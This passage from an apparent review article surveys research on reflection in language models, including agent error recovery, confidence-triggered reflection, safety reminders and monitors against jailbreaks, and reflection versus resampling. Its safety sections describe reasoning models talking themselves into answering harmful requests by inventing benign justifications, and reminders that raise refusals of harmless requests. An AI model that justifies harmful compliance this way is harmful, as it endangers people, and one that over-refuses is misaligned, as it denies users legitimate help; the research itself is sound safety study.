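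Weatherhead and colleagues adapted their procedure from a 2024 experiment by Renze and Guven, who found much larger gains from reflection. Some of the agents in that experiment were told only that their answer was wrong. But the questions were multiple-choice, so even this message helped by ruling out an option, as it did in the experiment by Tao and colleagues. If a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and guesses at random among the other three options whenever it is told it was wrong, its score rises to 86.7% without any reflection. Ruling out one riddle helps far less because there are so many other possible riddles.

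### Training agents on their failures

Developers can also train a model with failure signals from a program that checks outcomes, so that the model corrects itself better when no such check is available. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) first measured how often Qwen3-8B recovered from its own errors in two tests of multi-step tool use. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, found errors in 83.7% of the runs. Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.7% of the wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the flawed runs. On the harder test, τ²-Bench, that share was only 3.4%.

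Their method looks for points in a failed run where the agent should have reconsidered. It finds them by comparing runs of the same task that begin identically but end with different rewards, or by looking for loops, where the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same responses. A stronger model reads the relevant part of the run and writes a hint. The software then restores the saved state of the task, inserts the hint and lets the agent continue.

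If the original run earned reward r and the recovery run earned r′, every action after the hint receives the credit

(r′ − r)/σ,

limited to values between −1 and 1, where σ measures how much such differences vary. The agent's recovery therefore counts only to the extent that it improved the outcome. Before updating the model, the software removes the hint from the text, so the model learns to take the better actions without it.

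Li and Cai compared ReflectPO with Reinforce++, a general reinforcement-learning method, which reduced errors but hardly changed how often the agent recovered from them. With ReflectPO, the share of wrong steps the agent corrected was 2.49 percentage points higher, and the share of flawed runs in which it corrected every error was 2.70 points higher. These are modest gains from a low starting point, and the agent trained with ReflectPO still left around four in five wrong steps uncorrected.

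Overall task scores improved more, from 39.6 for the untrained model and 41.3 with Reinforce++ to 45.4 with ReflectPO. ReflectPO's more precise way of crediting individual actions in ordinary runs raised the score to 43.2 on its own, and practising recovery added about two more points.

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used real tool errors instead. The researchers logged 177,700 tool responses, about 14% of which were errors, such as timeouts. During training, they randomly replaced normal responses with errors of the same kinds. They also compared successful and failed runs to extract lessons, then had the model resume a failed run from just before its first mistake with the relevant lesson in the prompt. As in ReflectPO, they removed the lesson from the training examples and kept only the actions the model took after resuming. Their 8-billion-parameter agent scored higher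 on average than similar models trained with other reflection methods.

These agents still have to notice mistakes that produce no error message. In an example from Li and Cai, a user wanted a budget limit worth 20,000 renminbi. The agent correctly converted this to $2,857.14 but then set the limit at 20,000, and the tool returned no error. The agent noticed the mistake on its own and changed the limit. If the same mistake had been in a payment, the agent might not have been able to undo it.

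### When failure comes too late

For this reason, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PreFlect* that an agent should examine its plan before acting on it. If the agent deletes an important file, for example, a good diagnosis won't bring the file back.

Leaving aside false alarms, checking an action in advance is worthwhile when qsD > c, where q is the probability that the action causes irreversible damage, D is the cost of that damage, s is the share of such mistakes the check prevents, and c is the cost of the check. If one deletion in 500 destroys something worth $1,000 and the check catches half of these mistakes, it saves an average of $1 per deletion, far more than a short piece of reasoning costs. Reflecting after the failure would save nothing. The developer can require a check only before actions such as deletions and payments. Where possible, the developer can also run the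 action on a copy first, which provides a real failure signal without the damage.

PreFlect uses another instance of the same model to review the plans of an agent that searches the web and reads files. The reviewer compares each plan with a list of common planning errors and has it rewritten if necessary. The agent can also request a new plan when it runs into obstacles during the task, and the reviewer checks that plan too.

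Wang and colleagues tested this on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of research. With GPT-4.1, the results were:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Agent without added reflection | 46.1% |
| With Reflexion | 49.7% |
| With Self-Refine | 49.7% |
| With PreFlect, but no list of planning errors | 50.3% |
| With PreFlect, but no new plans during the task | 51.5% |
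| With PreFlect | 58.2% |

The full method solved 14 more tasks than Reflexion, and 11 more with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cost 17.6% more to run than the agent without added reflection, not counting the cost of preparing the list.

These results don't establish that reflecting before acting is better than reflecting after a failure. The paper doesn't describe the failure signal Reflexion received, and an unreliable one would have put Reflexion at a disadvantage. The questions involve finding information rather than taking irreversible actions, so the experiment doesn't test the argument about such actions.

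Without the list, PreFlect solved just one more task than Reflexion, and the list came from earlier failures. To make it, the researchers ran the agent three times on each of 100 other questions and kept the 32 on which it had both succeeded and failed. A model compared the successful and failed runs, and the researchers reduced its findings to three general errors, such as accepting an answer without checking it against every condition in the question. The reviewer then found a serious flaw in 74% of the plans it read.

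The agent also needed failure signals while it worked. In one task, it had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 steps of error messages and irrelevant results, it asked for a new plan and proposed looking for an archived picture of the page. The reviewer objected that the agent's tools couldn't retrieve the picture and told it to read the archived page's source text instead, which led to the answer three steps later. Removing either the list or the new plans made during the task eliminated more than half of PreFlect's gain over the basic agent.

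## Do warning signs during generation make a good trigger for reflection?

Warning signs can help decide when a model should reflect, but the evidence for the most common one, the model's confidence, is limited. In small tests on mathematics, reflecting when confidence fell raised accuracy. In a safety test, inserting a reminder when confidence was high did less damage to ordinary answers than inserting one every time, but it stopped fewer harmful answers. Inserting the reminder when confidence was low worked about as well. The best safety results came from a separate model that reads the reasoning and objects to its content.

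### What confidence measures

Next-token entropy depends only on the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If one token has a probability of 80% and another 20%, the entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. Many programs use natural logarithms, which give 0.50 nats for the same probabilities.

The model already computes the next-token probabilities, so monitoring their entropy takes almost no extra compute. But entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which is only loosely related to whether the text is correct. It may be high in the middle of a correct proof because "so" and "therefore" are equally likely to come next. And after writing that 7 × 8 is 54, a model may finish the calculation with near certainty, because every later step follows from the mistake.

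*ConCISE* (2025), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, found that reasoning models often reflect after correct steps. It explains this by assuming that a model reflects when its internal confidence falls below a threshold. If that assumption is right, a trigger based on low confidence may interrupt the model at many points where it would have reconsidered anyway, including many where nothing was wrong.

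### Reflecting when confidence falls

In Reflective Confidence, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in December 2025, the software takes the k most likely candidates for each token and averages their log-probabilities:

C = (1/k) Σ log p.

It then averages C over a window of recent tokens, so that a single low-confidence token doesn't cause an interruption. The printed formula for C seems to lack a minus sign, because the paper treats a higher value as more confidence, but the formula gives a higher value when the model is less sure. With two candidates, C is −0.69 for an even split and −2.31 for a 99-to-1 split.

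To set the threshold, the software generates some warm-up solutions, records the lowest average confidence in each, and takes the 10th percentile of these minimums. When the average confidence in a new solution drops below the threshold, the software pauses generation, asks the model to review what it has written, adds the correction, and lets the model continue.

Zeng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. In the larger of two tests, the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, half of them warm-ups:

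| What happened when confidence fell | Problems solved | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary majority vote) | 21 | 16.7 million |
| The software abandoned the solution | 22 | 15.6 million |
| The model went back one sentence and tried again | 23 | 16.5 million |
| The model reflected | 25 | 18.0 million |

The last two methods had the same trigger, so the difference between their results, only two problems, is what reflection added. The results for individual solutions are more convincing. After reflection, 65.8% of the interrupted solutions reached the right answer, compared with 35.4% after a simple retry. The researchers don't report how many would have been right without any interruption, and they didn't try reflecting at random points. Their experiment therefore supports reflecting over retrying but gives little evidence about whether low confidence is a good time to reflect.

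The "10th percentile" also set a different threshold in each test. With 16 warm-up solutions, it is the second-lowest of their minimums, so a new solution should fall below it about 12% of the time. The smaller test had only one warm-up solution, and a second solution should fall below its minimum about half the time. Reflection solved 24 problems in that test and ordinary voting solved 19, so a trigger that fired about four times as often still appeared to help.

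*Forgetting as a Feature* (Tran, Steenhuis and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for the same technique on other tasks. With Llama 3 70B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.4% to 84.6%, while abandoning low-confidence solutions gave 81.9%. Scores rose from 65.2% to 69.5% on HotpotQA and from 75.1% to 78.9% on HumanEval.

Tran and colleagues then varied the threshold on GSM8K and found that the 10th percentile worked best. The 5th percentile missed opportunities for correction, while looser thresholds caused too many interventions, some of them harmful. The trigger formula predicts this pattern, because a looser threshold triggers reflection on more solutions that were already right, which reflection can only make wrong.

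The researchers also inspected 100 of the reflections and found calculation errors in 45% and misread steps or quantities in 28%. In one, the model had used the number of apples in a box (four) instead of their price ($3). Its confidence fell, and on review it found the mistake and reached the right answer of $9.

The paper is a weak source, however. Its method section describes selecting earlier text in a way that imitates human forgetting, but its experiments test Reflective Confidence instead, with no explanation of the change. The averaging window was 2,048 tokens, probably longer than most GSM8K solutions, so the "recent" average would usually have covered the whole solution.

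*Confident First, Reflective Second* uses a model's reported confidence in its answer as the trigger for reflection. In one example, the model had seen a quick preview of a video and eight frames, which showed two mugshots. It reported low confidence, looked at more frames, found a third mugshot and corrected its answer. The additional frames gave the model new evidence, whereas rereading a mathematical solution does not.

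The paper also finds that training a model to reflect by rewarding only its final answer weakens the incentive to get the first answer right. Let ρ again be the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects, and δ the share of right ones it spoils. Each extra point of first-answer accuracy then raises final accuracy by only 1 − ρ − δ points, or 0.7 points if ρ is 0.2 and δ is 0.1. As reflection gets better at correcting mistakes, training rewards a correct first answer less. In the paper's experiments, this kind of training made reflection useful but left first-answer accuracy flat.

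### Reminding a model when it is certain

SafeRemind, which Kim and colleagues introduced in January 2026, runs while a reasoning model writes its chain of thought:

1. The model reasons as usual until it ends a line.
2. The software computes the entropy of the next token.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5 and the software hasn't yet inserted a reminder, it adds one to the reasoning.
4. The model continues from there, and answers once it has finished reasoning.

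If the software uses natural logarithms, the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to the 80–20 split above. The reminder begins with a question, "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?", but it also instructs the model not to respond if the request involves any of the kinds of harm it lists, and warns that a disclaimer may not be enough.

Kim and colleagues based the rule on 87 responses to harmful requests by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They had GPT-4.1 label each paragraph of the reasoning. Paragraphs that questioned whether the request was acceptable made up 15% of the reasoning in safe responses and 4% in unsafe ones. The average entropy just before such a paragraph was 1.30, compared with 1.45 to 1.55 before other kinds of paragraph. They interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a line of reasoning, and they insert the reminder at such moments to imitate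 the way it questions requests on its own.

A simpler explanation for the low entropy is that paragraphs that question a request often open with "Wait", and entropy is low before any predictable word, whatever the state of the model's reasoning. The average of 1.30 is also far above the threshold, so SafeRemind doesn't act at the typical point where this model questions itself.

### Why opposite signs can both work

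Reflective Confidence acts when the model is unsure and SafeRemind when it is sure, which may suit the failures they target. A model that has made a mistake in a proof may struggle to continue, whereas a harmful answer may be easy to write once the model has started it. Both methods could trigger in the same response, because Reflective Confidence averages over a long stretch of text while SafeRemind uses one token after a line break.

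Kim and colleagues also tried the reverse of their rule, inserting the reminder when entropy was above a threshold. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, labelled the answers to 100 harmful requests, and the safety score is the share it labelled safe. The harmless requests are the 250 from XSTest.

| When the software inserted the reminder | Safety score | Harmless requests refused |
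|---|---|---|
| Never | 53.0% | 4.4% |
| Entropy below 0.5 | 90.0% | 19.2% |
| Entropy below 1.0 | 94.0% | 27.2% |
| Entropy below 1.5 | 95.0% | 27.6% |
| Entropy below 2.0 | 96.0% | 28.0% |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 90.0% | 24.4% |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 86.0% | 18.4% |
| Entropy above 1.5 | 73.0% | 8.8% |
| Entropy above 2.0 | 57.0% | 4.4% |

According to the paper, low entropy consistently gives higher safety scores. But with a threshold of 0.5, the two rules tie at 90.0%, and the low-entropy rule's advantage is that it refuses 13 fewer harmless requests. With a threshold of 1.0, the high-entropy rule scores four points lower on safety and refuses two fewer harmless requests. These differences are too small to show that a reminder works best when the model is certain.

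High entropy may even help indicate when to trigger reflection. The rule "above 1.5" raised the safety score by 20 points and refusals of harmless requests by 4.4 points. Applying the default rule to a random 30% of requests would increase refusals by the same amount but raise the safety score by only about 11 points.

### Triggered and constant reminders compared

Kim and colleagues also compared SafeRemind with reminders at fixed places, again using DeepSeek-R1 7B:

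| Reminder | Safety score | Harmless requests refused | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always in the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the reasoning, triggered by low entropy | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

Always inserting the reminder in the reasoning produced a safe answer to every harmful request. With the trigger, ten of the 100 answers were unsafe, but the model refused 31 fewer harmless requests and solved 33 more of the 500 mathematics problems. The paper's text gives the loss in mathematics score from the constant reminder as 14.0 points, but that figure is for reminders in the answer. Reminders in the reasoning lowered the score by 8.8 points. With the reminder in the answer, the model also refused 9.2% of the mathematics problems.

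The constant reminder might suit a service that expects many harmful requests, while the triggered one is probably more useful for a general assistant. The difference in refusals would be smaller in everyday use, though, because XSTest consists of questions that look harmful.

Part of the triggered version's advantage could come from using fewer reminders. If a developer used the constant reminder on a random 79% of requests and no reminder on the rest, the expected safety score would also be 90%, but the model would refuse about 26% of the harmless requests and solve about 81% of the mathematics problems. SafeRemind refused 19.2% and solved 86.2%, so using fewer reminders doesn't explain all of its advantage.

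The cause could still be something other than entropy. SafeRemind adds at most one reminder, never before the end of the first line, and the paper doesn't specify how often or how early the constant version adds reminders. The best control would insert the same reminder at a random line break in the same share of responses. Kim and colleagues report no such test, and their results with the reversed rule suggest that the exact timing may matter little.

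The trigger also fires on harmless requests. Refusals of these requests rose by almost 15 percentage points, so the software must have inserted the reminder in at least that share of them. Allowing up to four reminders per response raised the safety score to 97.0% and refusals of harmless requests to 24.4%.

SafeRemind improved the safety of all five reasoning models tested, raising the score of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 71% to 98%. The 7B model's score stayed between 88% and 97% under four kinds of jailbreak, but this was a fairly easy test. The researchers wrote the attacks against the undefended model, and even that model gave more safe answers under three of the four attacks than it did to the plain requests.

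The content of the reminder seems to have mattered more than its timing. The safety score was 68.0% when the model wrote a reminder for each request and 90.0% when the text was fixed. Kim and colleagues found that the harmful request influenced the wording of the model's reminders and made them vague.

### Reasoning that weakens safety

Token probabilities don't directly indicate what a model is reasoning about, and that reasoning can itself lead the model to comply with a harmful request. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (October 2025), Yong and Bach tested models trained to reason about mathematics or code. The share of requests in a safety benchmark that the models answered harmfully rose from under 5% before that training to between 60% and 95% after it, without any trick by the user.

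In 20–60% of these failures, the reasoning contained a justification that the user had not supplied, such as an assumption that the user meant well or that the question was hypothetical. In more than 85% of such cases, the model had first identified the request as harmful. The models answered correctly 95–99% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them directly whether the requests were safe.

To find out whether the justifications mattered, the researchers measured how far each sentence moved the internal vectors of one model, s1.1-7B, along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. A justification raised compliance by 3.1 on their scale and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When they regenerated the same sentence until it no longer contained a justification, the changes were only −0.2 and 0.1. Pushing the vectors back towards perceived harmfulness after a justification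 made the model refuse more often.

Training can also limit the damage. Adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the model's training data raised its refusal rate on safety benchmarks above 95%, with no loss of reasoning ability. The model still gave a justification for complying in about 37% of its safe responses, even though it refused.

If reasoning can lead to harmful answers, more reasoning might make a model less safe. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the DeepSeek-R1 models by controlling how long they reasoned. One version skipped the reasoning, and another began it with a ready-made sentence saying that little thought was needed. The third used budget forcing, which kept the model from ending its reasoning until it had been blocked ten times or had written 10,000 tokens.

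All three versions were safer than normal reasoning, and the one with no reasoning was the safest. Yong and Bach explain that a model can't reason its way into complying if it doesn't reason. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the longest version helped because it gave the model more opportunity to reconsider unsafe plans. Their judge, a Llama Guard model, may also have labeled some of the long outputs safe because they were nonsense. Budget forcing can cause repetitive loops, and Kim and colleagues found that Llama Guard labels repetitive nonsense as safe.

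They then had the judge label the reasoning and the answer separately, which shows how well the content of the reasoning works as a warning sign. On the StrongReject benchmark, the judge marked the reasoning as unsafe in 95% of the cases with an unsafe answer and 35% of those with a safe one. On a set of jailbreaks, the figures were 85% and 14%. The content is a useful signal, but these tests included only harmful requests, so they don't show how often the judge would flag harmless ones. In an earlier check, the judge matched human labels 88.2% of the time.

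### A monitor that reads the reasoning

SafeThink, from *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, February 2026), uses this kind of signal in models that reason about images as well as text. After each reasoning step, a separate safety model scores the reasoning so far from −1 to 1. If the score is below zero, the software rejects the latest step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model write the step again. The safety model is therefore a fallible detector rather than a warning sign like confidence.

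On one set of jailbreaks, SafeThink reduced the attack success rate for the model LlamaV-o1 from 63.33% to 5.74%. On a set of attacks that use images, it reduced the rate for R1-Onevision from 69.07% to 5.65%. The researchers generated three responses to each attack and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful, so these rates would have been lower with a single response.

They also compared SafeThink with two of the methods from *SafeChain* and with a fixed prefix, "Let's think about safety first", which opens the reasoning on every request. MathVista is a test of mathematical reasoning about images. These are averages over several models:

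| Defence | Attack success rate | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01% | 63.51% |
| No reasoning | 31.09% | 54.41% |
| Very short reasoning | 31.78% | 52.98% |
| Fixed safety prefix | 31.75% | 60.86% |
| SafeThink | 5.30% | 63.46% |

SafeThink did far better than the fixed prefix on safety and preserved almost all of the models' accuracy. Without any reasoning, the models still produced harmful output in almost a third of the attacks, so self-justification can't be the only cause of their failures.

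The comparison with the prefix comes closest to testing triggered reminders against constant ones, but the methods differ in more than timing. SafeThink also uses different wording, rejects unsafe steps and can intervene repeatedly. Rejecting steps doesn't explain the result by itself. When the researchers sampled up to 20 versions of a step without the phrase and kept the safest, the score stayed below the threshold, but with the phrase two samples were enough to reach it.

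The word "safely" was essential, because the more general prompt "Wait, think again" didn't bring these models' reasoning above the threshold.

Most of the benefit came from interventions in the first three steps, so a useful further test would be to insert "Wait, think safely" into those steps every time, without the monitor. If that worked nearly as well against attacks, the monitor would mainly be useful for avoiding interventions on harmless requests.

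SafeThink slowed responses only slightly. The average response took roughly seven to nine seconds with no defence, and SafeThink added between 0.11 and 0.64 seconds, depending on the model. However, Ghosal and colleagues timed it only on jailbreak prompts. A refusal is usually shorter than a full answer, which could hide some of the time the monitor adds. The monitor, Llama Guard 3, also needs a lot of extra memory because it has eight billion parameters, about as many as most of the models it checked.

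The MathVista result shows that the monitor rarely disrupts ordinary mathematics at the chosen threshold. With a stricter threshold of 0.3, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.4% for R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% for LlamaV-o1. The researchers attribute the drop to unnecessary interventions, which Tran and colleagues also reported with loose confidence thresholds. SafeThink was not tested on harmless requests that look harmful, so its effect on over-refusal is unknown.

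### Reminders in deployed assistants

At least one company uses conditional reminders in a public product. Anthropic tells Claude Opus 4.7 in its system prompt, dated 16 April 2026, that the model may receive reminders or warnings when a user's message triggers a classifier or meets some other condition. The prompt lists six reminders and warnings, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations.

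The prompt explains only the last of these, the long-conversation reminder, which Anthropic adds to the end of a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. The prompt also warns that users can add text that claims to come from Anthropic, so Claude should be cautious if such text encourages it to act against its values. Anthropic states that its own reminders never loosen the model's restrictions.

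In the prompt's section on child safety, Anthropic also tells Claude to treat its own reasoning as a warning sign. If Claude finds itself reframing a request to make it acceptable, it should refuse. For weapons, Anthropic tells Claude not to justify an answer by assuming a legitimate research purpose. Both instructions address the kind of self-justification that Yong and Bach describe, although the prompt doesn't mention their research.

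In this prompt, Anthropic doesn't give the reminders' wording or any figures on their frequency, the classifiers' accuracy or the reminders' effect on the quality of Claude's answers. Newer models have their own prompts, which may differ. The published text is also incomplete. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, and its answer included rules for the tool that aren't in its published prompt.

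## Is reflection worth its cost compared with sampling another answer?

When researchers give both methods the same amount of computation, reflecting on an answer works better than sampling new ones in some experiments and worse in others. Reflection is most useful when the first attempt contains a lot of usable work, or when feedback gives the model information that a fresh attempt would lack.

### What the same tokens could buy

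Reflection uses extra computation, so a higher score is weak evidence that it is worth using unless an alternative gets the same amount. The usual alternative is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times without seeing its earlier answers and the software picks the most common result. A useful vote needs at least three answers, because two different answers would tie. If each answer has an independent 70% chance of being right, at least two out of three are right 78.4% of the time. If the chance is 40%, that figure falls to 35.2%, so voting can lower accuracy when the wrong answers agree.

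Another alternative is to discard an attempt and have the model start again from the original question. If a reliable test can recognise a right answer, k independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If p is 30%, three attempts succeed 65.7% of the time, but if p is 1%, the model needs 69 attempts for an even chance. As a result, once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more computation, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes.

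Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens, and reviewing and rewriting it takes another 1,500. The average cost per question is then:

| Method | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Answer once | 1,000 |
| Review a fifth of the answers, with a free detector | 1,300 |
| Review a fifth, with a detector that writes 200 tokens per answer | 1,500 |
| Review every answer | 2,500 |
| Vote among three answers | 3,000 |

If the detector flags a share q of the answers and each review takes R tokens, reviewing only the flagged answers uses fewer tokens than reviewing all of them as long as the detector uses fewer than (1 − q)R tokens per answer. Here the limit is 1,200 tokens. A confidence measure or a software test generates no tokens, but a model that reasons at length about every answer could exceed the limit.

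This count leaves out the tokens the model reads when it reviews its first answer, which usually cost less per token than the ones it writes. It also leaves out waiting time. A model can write independent answers at the same time, but it can't start a review until the first answer is finished.

### Repairing programs or writing new ones

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of reflection and resampling in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, allowing the same total number of programs in each condition. In one condition, when a program failed its tests, the model explained the failure and wrote a repair. In the other, the model wrote every program from scratch, and the software used the same tests to find one that worked. The tests gave both conditions a reliable error signal, which the model used for reflection only in the first.

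Whether repair beat sampling new programs depended on how Olausson and colleagues split the budget between first attempts and repairs. On 300 programming tasks from APPS, when GPT-4 wrote ten programs and one repair for each that failed, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 new programs. With two programs and ten repairs for each that failed, it was 0.97 times that of 22 new programs. The researchers suggest that a larger first set is more likely to contain a program that is nearly right. Counting programs favours repair because it ignores the tokens spent on explanations, but the overall trends were the same when they counted tokens.

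Better explanations of errors made repair much more worthwhile. On APPS, repair with GPT-3.5 did better than fresh sampling when GPT-4 explained the errors. The researchers also had 16 people explain 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs worked 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in 7 of 80.

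The models in that study are now old. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested newer ones in October 2026 and counted the cost of every call in dollars. Qwen3-Next-80B, an inexpensive open model, solved the following numbers of 100 programming problems:

| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 76 | $0.019 |
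| Criticise the program and revise it if necessary | 76 | $0.025 |
| Write two programs and keep the one that passes more public examples | 82 | $0.038 |

Even in the first condition, the model could run its program on the public examples before submitting it, so there was less left to fix in the revision. Across five models, keeping the better of two programs solved every problem that a single attempt had solved, plus 31 more.

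Extra samples help only if the software can pick a good one. When each model wrote three programs and judged them itself, the five models submitted 376 correct programs out of 500. Using the public examples to choose among the same programs would have given 453 correct programs. Much of the loss came from cases where the model returned no usable choice when judging. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised the total to 437.

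### Reflection against majority voting

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) gave several methods up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Reflexion could use ten attempts and nine reflections. Majority voting did as well as the more complex methods on HotpotQA and regularly beat them on the other datasets. The paper attributes much of the complex methods' reported success to larger budgets.

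In December 2025, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, made a similar comparison with three small reasoning models. They either gave the whole budget to one attempt or divided it among three calls. With reflection, the model used the three calls to answer, criticise the answer and revise it. Adding up their results for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 gives these totals out of 180:

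| Total thinking tokens | One long attempt | Majority vote of three | One round of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 84 | 69 | 70 |
| 12,000 | 93 | 79 | 74 |
| 24,000 | 94 | 98 | 92 |

Reflection did about as well as voting at the smallest budget and slightly worse at the larger ones. One long attempt beat both until the budget reached 24,000 tokens, perhaps because a third of a smaller budget was not enough to solve a hard problem.

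Iacobacci and colleagues conclude that simply increasing the thinking budget isn't the best use of computation. Their results support this mainly for another method, in which a final call reads three independent answers and combines them. That method solved 105 problems with 24,000 tokens, but most of its advantage over one long attempt came from one model, Qwen3-8B. The software enforced the token budgets only as minimums, through budget forcing, so actual use may have differed.

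In a separate test of triggered reflection on AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B judged its own answer and tried again if it judged the answer wrong. With a thinking budget of 4,000 tokens, it solved 14 of the 30 problems in a single attempt, 12 when it retried with reflection, and 20 when it retried from scratch. This seems to favour restarting, but the temperature was zero, so a fresh start should have produced nearly the same answer as before, and something else may explain the gain.

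In the mathematics part of the October 2026 study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 problems in one attempt and 48 after criticising and revising its work, at a cost of $0.096 per problem. One of the two gains came from filling in a blank answer rather than correcting a wrong one. A vote among three answers would have solved 50 problems at $0.144 each, and letting the model choose among three answers solved 52 at $0.176 each. But Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 57 in a single attempt at $0.103 each. A developer may do better to switch models than to pay for reflection or more samples, although DeepSeek costs about half as much at off-peak times.

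Other experiments favour reflection. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), a Qwen3 model that repeatedly refined its answer beat majority voting on GPQA Diamond by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a competitive programming model that repeatedly checked and refined its solutions reached about 49% accuracy at 160,000 tokens per problem, compared with 45% for parallel attempts. Combining the two methods worked best, with up to 16 independent attempts and 16 rounds of refinement in each. These results show that fresh samples are not always better than reflection, though part of reflection's advantage at small budgets may again be that majority voting divides the tokens among several short attempts.

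### Continuing or starting again

A similar choice, between continuing and restarting, arises partway through an answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compared the two options to test the claim that reasoning models have breakthrough moments, when accumulated reasoning suddenly leads to a solution.

Researchers can look for breakthroughs in a solution by cutting it off at different points and having the model finish it from each one within a fixed number of tokens. If the model mostly fails from early points and succeeds from later ones, it may have made a breakthrough in between, or the remaining work may have become short enough to fit within the limit.

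Bulut's restart control separates these explanations. For a cut after t tokens, with B tokens allowed for finishing, the advantage of keeping the earlier reasoning is

adv(t) = p(t) − R(t + B),

where p(t) is the success rate from the cut and R(t + B) is the success rate of fresh attempts with the same total budget. Suppose a model succeeds 75% of the time when it continues from token 3,072 with 1,024 more. If fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens also succeed 75% of the time, the earlier reasoning had no special value.

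The experiment tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems. A combination of problem and model counted as a real breakthrough if continuing succeeded at least 75% of the time and beat restarting by at least 50 percentage points, while fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens succeeded less than 75% of the time. Only one of the 178 combinations qualified.

The evidence better supports the more modest claim that partial reasoning saves computation. Bulut examined 13 of Ministral's solutions. The tested budgets allowed an exact comparison for nine of them, and continuing beat restarting in all nine, by a median of 31 points. But fresh attempts with the largest tested budget reached a 75% success rate on 11 of the 13 problems, so the earlier reasoning usually reduced the computation needed to succeed rather than making an otherwise impossible solution possible.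 These 13 solutions don't show how often continuing is better in general, because Bulut selected them on the basis that continuing from the last cut often worked.

Whether a restart helps also depends on why the model failed. On the later set of problems, excluding those solvable almost immediately, Ministral solved none when starting from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Gemma's rate stayed between 10% and 12%. Ministral had mostly needed more tokens, while Gemma apparently lacked the ability, at least within these budgets.

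Bulut's results also give a reason to be careful with early warning signs. In data from a distilled DeepSeek model, a classifier that read internal vectors after four tokens scored a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 85% of the time. When Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, the figure was 49.6%, no better than chance, because the classifier had mostly learned which problems were hard. Such a signal could direct reflection to hard problems, but it couldn't identify which attempt at a problem had gone wrong. A later check did find a small signal among attempts at the same problem, concentrated in three of the 22 problems examined.

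### Suppressing reflection words

If reflection is often a poor use of tokens, removing some of it might save tokens without reducing accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* with a method called NoWait. They identified words that often mark reflection in a model's solutions, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check". NoWait gives these words very low scores before the model picks each token, so the model almost never chooses them.

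| Model | Test | Normal accuracy | With NoWait | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | 30% |
| | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 16% |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 28% |
| | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 26% |
| | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 13% |
| | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 16% |
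| | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14% |

AMC is easier than AIME. These accuracy changes are small for tests with 30 or 40 problems, so the table mainly shows that the models could write less without an obvious loss of accuracy. The researchers found larger losses in other models. Smaller Qwen3 models, trained by distillation, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Kimi-VL, which reasons about images, wrote about half as much on average and lost 3.4 points.

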